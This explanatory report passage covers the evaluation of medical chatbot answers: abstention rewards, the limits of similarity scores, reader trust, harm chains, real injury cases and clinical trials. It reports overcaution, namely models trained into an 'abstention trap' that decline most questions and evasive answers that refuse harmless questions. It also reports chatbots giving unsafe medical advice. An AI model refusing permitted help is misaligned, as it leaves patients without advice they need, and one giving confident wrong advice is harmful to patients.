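Most tests set the penalty L at zero, so guessing never scores worse than declining. With a penalty of three points, guessing scores better on average only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right dose, guessing earns an average of 0.6 points on an ordinary test, but −0.6 with the penalty. Because an ordinary test doesn't penalize errors, it would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined far more often and made far fewer errors in the comparison described earlier.

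Kalai and colleagues tested how this scoring affects a simple safeguard. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and declined to answer a question if its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
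| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and decline otherwise. Stating the penalty was not enough by itself. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. Patients also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be.

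### Training models to decline

Developers can also change the reward used in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-way reward that gives −1 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, and so can't teach the model to prefer declining to being wrong. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, averaged over four general-knowledge tests on which it could consult retrieved documents.

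| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half but lowered accuracy by about eight points. When the model did answer, it was still wrong 30% of the time, so a reader couldn't assume an answer was correct just because the model gave one.

Later work found that this reward can make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model's attempts at a question often include wrong answers and refusals but no right answer, so declining earns the better reward. The model may then learn to decline before it learns to find the right answer.

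Wei and colleagues' results only partly support their explanation that the model refuses because it recognises what it doesn't know. On the hardest of the four tests, without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 91% of the questions after training, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the more encouraging finding that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The right size of reward for medicine remains uncertain, because a refusal can also harm a patient who needs urgent advice.

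### Why similarity scores miss contradictions

Some evaluators measure how similar an answer is to the reference text instead of giving verdicts. This fails badly when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. For example, "stop warfarin before the procedure" and "do not stop warfarin before the procedure" differ by only two words but give opposite instructions. Warfarin prevents blood clots, so a patient who wrongly keeps taking it before an operation may bleed, and one who wrongly stops may have a stroke.

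A common measure is cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and compares their directions:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of list a as a vector. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often each word appears. The table compares each of two sentences with "stop warfarin before the procedure".

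| Sentence | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Do not stop warfarin before the procedure | 5 ÷ √(5 × 7) | 0.85 |
| Discontinue warfarin ahead of surgery | 1 ÷ √(5 × 5) | 0.20 |

The opposite instruction scores more than four times as high as the one that agrees. Modern systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model produces to represent meaning. Embeddings capture the relation between "stop" and "discontinue", but they often give negation too little weight.

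Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase. Nine embedding models gave the negation similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.97 and the paraphrase 0.82 to 0.95. Eight scored the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Embeddings did better on average, scoring the paraphrase as closer than the negation in 77% of cases among sentence pairs that people had judged almost equivalent.

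Similarity scores can also rate contradictory medical phrases as closer in meaning than equivalent ones. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, report similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour", depending on the method. "Renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC" scored 0.06, 0.25 and 0.74. With any of these methods, a cut-off low enough to accept the abbreviation would also accept the contradictory statement about the tumour.

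Similarity scores can make a reversal even harder to detect in longer texts, because the changed word is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.98 to its negation and 0.96 to a harmless rewording. Evaluators can still use similarity to find the relevant passage in a guideline, but they need a verifier to decide whether the claim contradicts it.

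### Whether readers notice errors

Readers can also mistake a wrong answer for a good one. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people without medical expertise to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and an AI model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many were willing to follow them.

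The study doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the answers differed in content as well as style. Its AI answers also came from an older model. But chatbots still tend to sound confident, and the BMJ Open audit of five chatbots found both a confident tone and faulty citations.

Other evidence suggests that readers are harder to mislead. *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study, varied the accuracy and tone of chatbot advice about symptoms and whether it came with a disclaimer. Participants often, but not always, identified the inaccurate advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than any other factor in the experiment. Trust was slightly higher among people who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice and among those who reported low health literacy.

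These findings are compatible if some errors are much easier to spot than others. Many people would doubt advice to ignore crushing chest pain, but few could tell that a plausible dose was twice the correct one. Someone who catches an obvious error may therefore miss a subtle one.

Participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. Developers therefore can't assume that adding "may" or "possibly" will warn readers. A specific statement, such as "I don't know the dose for someone with kidney disease", might work better because the patient would know what to check, but this also needs testing.

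Medical training doesn't fully protect against wrong AI output either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system incorrectly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' opinions of AI and its reliability made no clear difference. The system supplied a label rather than a written answer, so the study is evidence of reliance on AI but didn't test the effect of fluent writing.

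### A paired-edit test

An evaluator can separate the effect of errors from the effect of style by changing one at a time. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, a 2026 experiment, used a similar approach. GPT-4o rewrote five sets of hospital discharge instructions, either preserving the medical content or altering critical details in three places. Some versions also had key passages in bold. Participants saw the original beside the rewritten version, so they could find the errors by comparing the two. Patients at home usually have no original, so an evaluator who wants to know how they would respond should leave it out.

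A simpler version changes only one detail.

1. Take a correct answer that a clinician has checked against the reference text.
2. Make a copy with one dangerous change, such as 5 mg to 50 mg or "stop" to "do not stop". Leave every other word alone.
3. Make a badly written copy of the correct answer, with clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes but the same claims and about the same length.
4. Make a badly written copy that also contains the error.
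5. Have a second clinician confirm that the two correct versions are still correct and the other two contain only the intended error.
6. Show each reader one version at random, and ask whether anything in it is wrong and, if so, what.

Each reader should see only one version of an answer, because seeing both would make the difference obvious. The researchers should ask readers what is wrong with the answer, because readers may object to a correct sentence and miss the altered dose. The researchers should also tell readers afterwards which advice was false.

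The badly written copies provide the reverse test, which shows whether readers reject good advice because of how it reads. Suppose 100 people read each version, with these fictional results for the share who accept the answer as correct:

| | Well written | Badly written |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 55% |
| One wrong dose | 60% | 40% |

The wrong dose lowers acceptance by 15 points and the bad writing lowers it by 20, so these readers respond more to style than to a dangerous error. Although 40% of readers rejected the well-written answer with the wrong dose, 25% also rejected the correct version, so it would be misleading to report that 40% caught the error. With 100 readers per version, the 15-point difference between the well-written answers has a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points. The evaluator would need more readers and many different answers to measure it precisely.

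The same four versions can test an automated verifier. It should mark the altered claim as contradicted in both versions that contain it, and its other verdicts should stay the same. If its verdicts change when only the spelling changes, the verifier is reacting to style. The test can measure how often the verifier catches errors and how often it raises false alarms, but not its precision on real answers, where errors are much rarer.

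The choice of edits also affects the result. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The errors in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues are a realistic mix, mostly wrong numbers and recommendations with the wrong strength or logic. An evaluator who tests only reversed instructions would learn little about either kind of error.

### Separate scores from separate raters

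Accuracy and style need separate scores because an average can hide a dangerous answer. On a five-point scale, an answer with 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity averages 3.5, the same as one with 4 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, but only the second might be safe to give to a patient.

Separate scores for clarity and accuracy may still influence each other when the same person gives both. A rater may score a clear answer more generously for accuracy and look harder for mistakes in a clumsy one. Knowing who wrote the answer can also affect the scores. In the NEJM AI study, medical experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

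Most published evaluations have few raters to share the work. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health care studies that used human raters. The studies assessed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, usually with five or fewer raters. The most common raters were clinicians from a single specialty, who can judge a dose but may overestimate how well patients understand the instructions.

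Clinicians would do better to judge accuracy from a plain list of the answer's claims, with the patient's question and the reference text beside it, so that they see a dose, for example, without the reassuring prose around it. A separate group of patients could read the full answer and rate its clarity, ideally after explaining in their own words what they would do next. Their explanations would also reveal when patients misunderstand what to do even though every claim is correct.

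## How factual errors in answers lead to harm

A wrong claim in a chatbot's answer injures a patient only if a whole chain of events occurs:

1. The answer contains a wrong claim.
2. The patient reads the claim and believes it.
3. The patient acts on it.
4. Nobody intervenes.
5. The act does damage.

A contradiction rate measures how often a chatbot's answers disagree with a reference source, which is only the first step toward harm. Suppose a chatbot writes that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, when the reference text gives 1928. In another answer, it tells someone with rheumatoid arthritis to take their weekly dose of methotrexate every day. Both answers count as contradictions, but only the second is likely to harm a patient. Patients have died after taking their weekly dose daily.

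| | Penicillin in 1938 | Methotrexate every day |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions counted | 1 | 1 |
| What the patient might do | Nothing | Take seven times the intended dose |
| Who could intervene | No one needs to | A pharmacist, or a relative who reads the packet |
| Possible damage | None | Bone marrow failure and death |

A severity grade would distinguish these two claims, but it measures only how bad the harm could be, not how many patients would follow the advice or how often a pharmacist would stop them.

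Readers often fail to notice errors, and some may act on advice they don't fully trust. In a Canadian Medical Association survey reported by Global News, 27% of respondents trusted AI to provide accurate health information, but about 38% had used ChatGPT for treatment advice.

The association also surveyed 645 physicians in April 2026, according to CP24 (2026). McGill University (2026) reports that 97% of them had intervened to prevent harm or deal with its consequences after a patient followed false health information from the internet, including AI advice. That figure doesn't measure how often they intervened or how many cases involved a chatbot.

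### Unsafe answers to patients' questions

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, asked physicians whether chatbot answers could hurt someone. They collected 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", all seeking advice on adult medicine, women's health or children's health. Between September and December 2024, they put each question to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama, with no further instructions.

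One physician judged all four answers to a question, in random order and without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. An answer was acceptable if it was as good as a written reply from a board-certified specialist. Otherwise the physician marked it as problematic and recorded what was wrong. "Unsafe" meant that the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude, 27.5% for Gemini, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

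Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so it is unknown how often a second physician would have agreed. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates, because a strict physician would have been strict with all four chatbots. Newer models have replaced these versions, and a real user might give more detail than a short search query does.

Draelos and colleagues estimate that, with 43 million people in the United States asking chatbots medical questions, even a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean over 2 million a month. This assumes that everyday questions are as risky as the questions in their study, which left out requests for general knowledge because advice is more dangerous. Unsafe answers also don't always cause injury, since the patient may ignore them.

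### Dangerous answers that contradict nothing

Many of the dangerous answers in this study could pass a check against a reference text, because an answer can omit the most important advice even when every claim in it is correct. When asked what to do about a suicidal child, Llama sensibly told the parent to ask the child directly about suicidal thoughts, but it didn't say to go to an emergency department if the child was actively suicidal.

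Other answers were right for most people but dangerous for some. Gemini gave the common advice to eat potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, but it hadn't asked about kidney disease. For someone with chronic kidney disease, extra potassium can stop the heart. Failing to ask for necessary details was the most common fault in the study.

A chatbot can also accept a patient's mistaken assumption. For example, GPT-4o explained how to relieve sciatica in pregnancy without mentioning that back pain can be a sign of premature labour. Even if the advice agreed with every guideline on sciatica, it could delay urgent care for a patient in premature labour.

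Even a claim that the researchers call false may not be a contradiction. Llama wrote that most anaesthetics and pain medicines are safe during breastfeeding. The physician objected that many pain medicines are not, and that opioids can slow a baby's breathing. "Most are safe" and "many are not" can both be true, so under a strict definition the claim doesn't contradict the objection. The claim could still dangerously mislead a mother taking an opioid.

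A checklist can miss such answers too. Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician has listed it for that question, and there are countless ways to give bad advice.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

The NOHARM benchmark counts both kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues based its 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 counts as harmful advice, and failing to recommend one rated 7 to 9 counts as a harmful omission. Recommending an action at the bottom of the scale, or omitting one at the top, could cause severe harm.

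More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a verifier would miss if it checked only the claims in each answer.

The 80% figure may overstate the problem for doctors. The automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Patients are less able to fill such gaps, so an incomplete answer could be more dangerous for them than for the doctors in these cases.

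A model's omissions can also be much more harmful on one kind of question than on another. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4 (worst). Across ten of its "Golden Hour" scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and Claude Opus 0.5. Across nine "Harm Reduction" scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8, including one score of 4, while Claude Opus averaged 0.7. These averages are rough because some of the scores come from a single response. Still, a test with only the "Golden Hour" scenarios would have made the two models look about equally safe.

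### What people do with an answer

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to what a patient will take from a conversation with it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study of about 1,300 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then had to name possible causes and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

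When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details the chatbot needed and didn't always accept its correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and people acting out a scenario may try less hard than people who are ill. Still, the gap is large, and a test that gives a model the complete facts can't detect it.

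Doctors fail to use good advice in the same way. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases, with and without access to GPT-5.4. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many of the good recommendations it gave and still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model.

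These results are partly reassuring, because people who overlook correct advice will presumably overlook some wrong advice too. They also mean that halving a model's error rate won't necessarily halve the number of injuries.

### The bromide poisoning

The best-documented injury after chatbot advice is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily.

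As he recovered, the patient explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable two weeks after leaving.

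The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what ChatGPT told the patient. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

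If the man received a similar answer, it may have contained no false claim. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so a verifier with a chemistry reference would mark that claim as supported, and one with a dietary guideline would probably mark it as unverifiable. The answer would have been dangerous because it didn't warn him not to eat bromide.

Later accounts have made the case sound more certain. UVA Health, for instance, writes that the man "was told" that replacing table salt with sodium bromide was a good choice, but the case report doesn't establish that he was told this. Live Science reported in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment.

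### Later cases and ECRI's ranking

UVA Health also describes the death of a 19-year-old in California who combined kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, and Xanax, a sedative. ChatGPT had reportedly told him that the combination would "smooth out" his high, but the combination slowed his breathing. If that account is right, the answer would contradict any sound reference on mixing these drugs, like the false statement about Buspar and Zoloft in K-QA.

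CBS News (2026) reported that a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung that nearly killed him. A court assessing these claims would have to consider what he told the chatbot, what it answered, and whether he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

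Some reports also describe chatbots helping people. Draelos and colleagues list several, including a man with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, whom ChatGPT reportedly directed to hospital. In Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine*, a chatbot told the woman to call a poison centre, where a specialist could assess her. Such reports can't show whether help or harm is more common, because a patient who dies may leave nobody who knows about the conversation, and one who avoids an injury has little reason to report it.

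Safety organisations have to judge the risk without such a count. ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. In one ECRI test, described in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during an operation, over the patient's shoulder blade. Following this advice could burn the patient.

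ECRI chooses its hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and product tests. The ranking is therefore an informed judgement about which risks deserve attention, and chatbots' first place doesn't mean they injure more people than, for example, the counterfeit medical products in third. ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

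Products made for health questions can fail too. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health missed about 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies. A patient who wrongly stays at home can be harmed by going without care.

### An AI aid for clinicians in Kenya

The most extensive evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. A green signal means no concern, yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to open, and red marks an alert they must acknowledge. The tool's advice affects the patient only through the clinician, who makes every decision.

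In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool that used GPT-4o. Physicians who reviewed the notes from a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study, but the reviewers were independent.

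The published figures imply the following rates.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error in the notes | About 35% | About 29% |
| Treatment error in the notes | About 57% | About 49% |
| Patient not feeling better about a week later | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Treatment errors were also more than ten times as common as patients who didn't feel better, so most errors did no damage that patients noticed within a week. Many illnesses improve by themselves, and an unnecessary antibiotic may do no obvious harm. But only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up questions, and a week is too short to reveal a missed cancer.

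Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the tool's alerts. The clinician in the group without the tool couldn't see its warnings because it ran only in the background. The death in the other group came early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear. The reports contained no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk, though in three it failed to suggest a safer alternative.

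*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool that began in April 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool than without it.

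The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. After adjustment for this and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

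Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with a red alert. The experts rated 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, and reviewers attributed no serious injury in the trial to the tool. Clinicians may have filtered out some bad advice, but they also failed to follow good advice. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow the tool unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

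A clinician named Njeri credits an alert from an AI tool with helping her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

### Outscoring physicians on a test

On HealthBench Professional, a test that uses clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, the best AI system's written answers scored higher than physicians' answers. This is good evidence that AI can help clinicians decide what to do. However, OpenAI designed the test, and it doesn't track what happens to patients.

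Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made the much broader claim in September 2026 that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as Gounder reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Even if a model has more medical knowledge than any doctor, the Oxford study gives reason to doubt that patients will get the full benefit of it. A doctor can examine patients and ask about what they have left out.

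### Injuries per million answers

No study has yet measured how many injuries result per million chatbot health answers. In a typical example, a study of self-diagnosis described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct, but the researchers didn't measure how often the errors led to a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment.

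In a widely reported survey, Canadians who followed health advice from AI were five times as likely to report harm as those who didn't, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026). The survey relied on respondents' own reports, so it can't show how much of the harm the advice caused. People who are very ill or can't find a doctor may be more likely both to follow a chatbot's advice and to get worse.

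One could try to estimate the injury rate by multiplying the links of the chain:

injuries per million answers = 1,000,000 × share with a dangerous error × share of those believed × share acted on × share nobody stops × share that do damage

Suppose 1% of answers contain a dangerous error. Patients believe half of these errors and act on 20% of the ones they believe. Nobody intervenes in half of those cases, and 10% of the acts that nobody stops cause an injury. The result is 50 injuries per million answers. Halving each of the four shares after the error rate would lower the result to about 3, and doubling each would raise it to 800. These inputs are invented, but the example shows why the number of injuries would remain very uncertain even if the error rate were measured perfectly. The calculation also leaves out injuries from omissions.

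Measuring the injury rate directly would require following up a very large number of answers. If the rate were 50 injuries per million answers, a study that followed up a million would find about 50 injuries, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 66. The Kenyan trial was far too small for this. It found no serious injury caused by the tool among 4,693 patients, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 640 per million visits.

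Researchers would also need the conversations and the patients' medical records, as well as a comparison group, because a chatbot that causes some injuries may prevent others. OpenAI is better placed than most to attempt such a study, since some of its US users have already connected their medical records to ChatGPT and it could ask them for consent.

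## Whether factual consistency should come first in judging clinical use

An evaluator who has separate scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity still has to decide what to do when they conflict. One proposal is that facts should come first, so that an answer which contradicts the reference text fails however good it is in other ways. The argument for this has four premises:

1. False medical claims can cause serious harm.
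2. Patients often can't detect them.
3. Clear, warm writing makes a false claim more persuasive.
4. Anyone can check for contradictions against a public source.

Several researchers accept parts of this argument. Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, call consistency with authoritative medical sources vital to patient safety and write that even minor conflicts with guidelines can harm patients. Hasan (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, gives consistency with the reference passage half the weight in a combined score. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) comes closer to a pass mark by limiting answers with an obvious medical safety risk to 2 out of 5. But none of these schemes treats every contradiction, however small, as a failure.

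### Harm from false claims and from other faults

Sakib and colleagues give the example of an answer that suggests aspirin for a child with flu-like symptoms. The answer is on topic and may read well, but it contradicts clinical guidance. In these children, aspirin can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare condition that can damage the brain and liver.

Such cases show that false claims can be dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than other faults. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

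A model can also become more accurate but less safe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than its predecessor but did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments, so the simulated result may not carry over to real users. But an evaluator who looked only at factual errors would have seen an improvement and no reason to check further.

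A defender of the argument could reply that a false claim is worse than a missing one, because it can lead a patient who was safe to do something dangerous, while an incomplete answer leaves the patient free to ask again or see a doctor. That is fair for patients who know the answer is incomplete. But someone who has read clear instructions for dressing a foot wound has no reason to suspect that the chatbot left out the signs of a spreading infection.

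The opposite problem is that many false claims are harmless. Under a strict pass mark, an excellent answer about antibiotics would fail for giving the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin. The obvious remedy is to fail answers only for contradictions that could affect the patient's care. Gu and colleagues used a similar test for unsafe advice in their study of diabetic nerve pain. Reviewers had to identify a specific, plausible way the answer could change what a patient did, delay necessary care, lead to misuse of a medicine or cause a preventable injury. Vague or overconfident wording alone was not enough.

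### What patients can't detect

Readers often rate inaccurate chatbot answers about as highly as a doctor's, which is a good reason for someone else to check the facts. But patients are no better at recognizing advice that is correct in general but wrong for them. A man may know he has kidney disease without knowing that it affects which painkillers are safe for him.

The neuropathy study also found problems with answers about personal circumstances. Reviewers judged as unsafe 4 of the 25 answers (16%) about special populations, other illnesses or daily function, compared with 3 of the 60 (5%) about medicines. The highest rate was 6 of 35 (17%), for answers about creams, devices and pain that had not responded to treatment. These counts are small, so the differences could be due to chance.

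A contradiction check can catch some advice that is unsafe for a particular patient if the verifier reads the patient's question. "You can take ibuprofen" contradicts a guideline that rules it out for people with kidney disease, if the patient mentioned having the disease. If the patient didn't, a good chatbot would ask. Asking wouldn't improve its score on a contradiction check, and a chatbot that didn't ask could pass by giving advice that is right for most people.

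### Clear and warm writing

In a weighted average, clarity adds points whether or not the advice is right, but clear instructions make bad advice easier to follow. Gu and colleagues make this point about actionability, their measure of whether an answer gives patients definite steps to take. A highly actionable answer can help someone change a medicine inappropriately. For example, a chatbot might warn that doctors don't routinely recommend opioids for nerve pain and then list dose limits and formulations in detail. This is the best reason for some kind of pass mark, since clarity should count in an answer's favour only if the advice is safe to follow.

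There is less evidence on how often errors appear in persuasive answers. Sakib and colleagues compared three models' answers with public health pages on 48 topics. They report that 64.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 37.5% of GPT-4's combined high semantic similarity with factual contradictions, which they call fluent misinformation. These percentages are weak evidence about either fluency or error. A clumsy answer can also score well on semantic similarity. A general-purpose NLI classifier identified the contradictions, as in Hasan's study, and no clinician checked them.

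Clarity also matters for safety when the facts are right. The editorial *Generative AI and large language models in medicine* describes a study of answers about chronic heart failure in which the content was good overall but median actionability was only 20%. The most complete answers were also among the least readable. Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that people got little benefit from models that could produce the right answer. A facts-first rule can allow for this by scoring the clarity of answers that pass the factual check.

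### Checking against a public source

A hospital or patient group can repeat a contradiction check if the evaluator publishes the reference text and the verdicts. General ratings of quality are harder to reproduce. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians rate 250 outputs in ten domains, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy. Two clinicians chose the same point on a four-point scale only 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the group of ratings. They agreed on whether the output was good or bad 59% to 80% of the time, so with a pass mark in the middle of the scale, one clinician would often pass an output that another would fail.

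Reviewers can reach better agreement. In the neuropathy study, the five reviewers practised on 25 other answers and discussed their disagreements, then reached a kappa of 0.87 on whether an answer was unsafe.

Under a pass mark, a single false alarm fails an answer that would lose only a few points if scores were averaged. A verifier that wrongly flags only 3% of correct claims could fail nearly half of the correct answers that contain 20 claims. A correct answer can also fail because the reference is outdated. A clinician should therefore confirm each contradiction, and check that the reference is current, before an answer fails.

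Empty and vague answers also do well on this check because they seldom contradict anything. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest contradiction rate, at 18.8%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4 and 79.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that Gemini's more hedged answers may have scored as less contradictory while being harder to act on.

An evasive answer can do harm when the patient has nowhere else to go. Someone who can't afford a doctor, or lives hours from a clinic, may have only the chatbot's answer. *LiveMedBench* (2026) treats it as a failure when a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless medical question or sends someone with a minor condition to an emergency department. An unnecessary emergency visit can be expensive for the patient and takes up staff time.

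### Three scoring rules on three answers

The scoring rule can determine which answer ranks highest. Suppose a woman with diabetes and numb feet asks three chatbots what to do about a new blister. A fictional guideline tells patients to clean and cover the blister, keep weight off the foot, avoid soaking it in hot water and call a foot clinic within a day. It also tells them to go to hospital if redness spreads or they develop a fever.

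- The fluent answer is friendly, well organised and nearly complete, but it recommends soaking the foot in hot water. She can't feel heat in that foot, so she could burn herself badly.
- The plain answer tells her in clumsy sentences to clean and cover the blister, not to soak it and to call the clinic within a day. It leaves out keeping weight off the foot and the signs that she needs a hospital.
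- The evasive answer explains kindly that foot problems in diabetes have many causes and that a professional can advise her.

The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Evasive | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The weighted average gives accuracy 40% of the weight and the other two qualities 30% each. The pass mark uses the same average but sets the score to zero if the answer contradicts the guideline. The harm score multiplies the number of injuries expected among 100 readers by their severity, so a lower score is better. Suppose the fluent answer leads to ten burns with a severity of 4, the plain answer to two cases of late-treated infection with a severity of 6, and the evasive answer to five such cases.

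| Answer | Weighted average | Pass mark on facts | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | **8.2** | 0 | 40 |
| Plain | 7.0 | 7.0 | **12** |
| Evasive | 7.3 | **7.3** | 30 |

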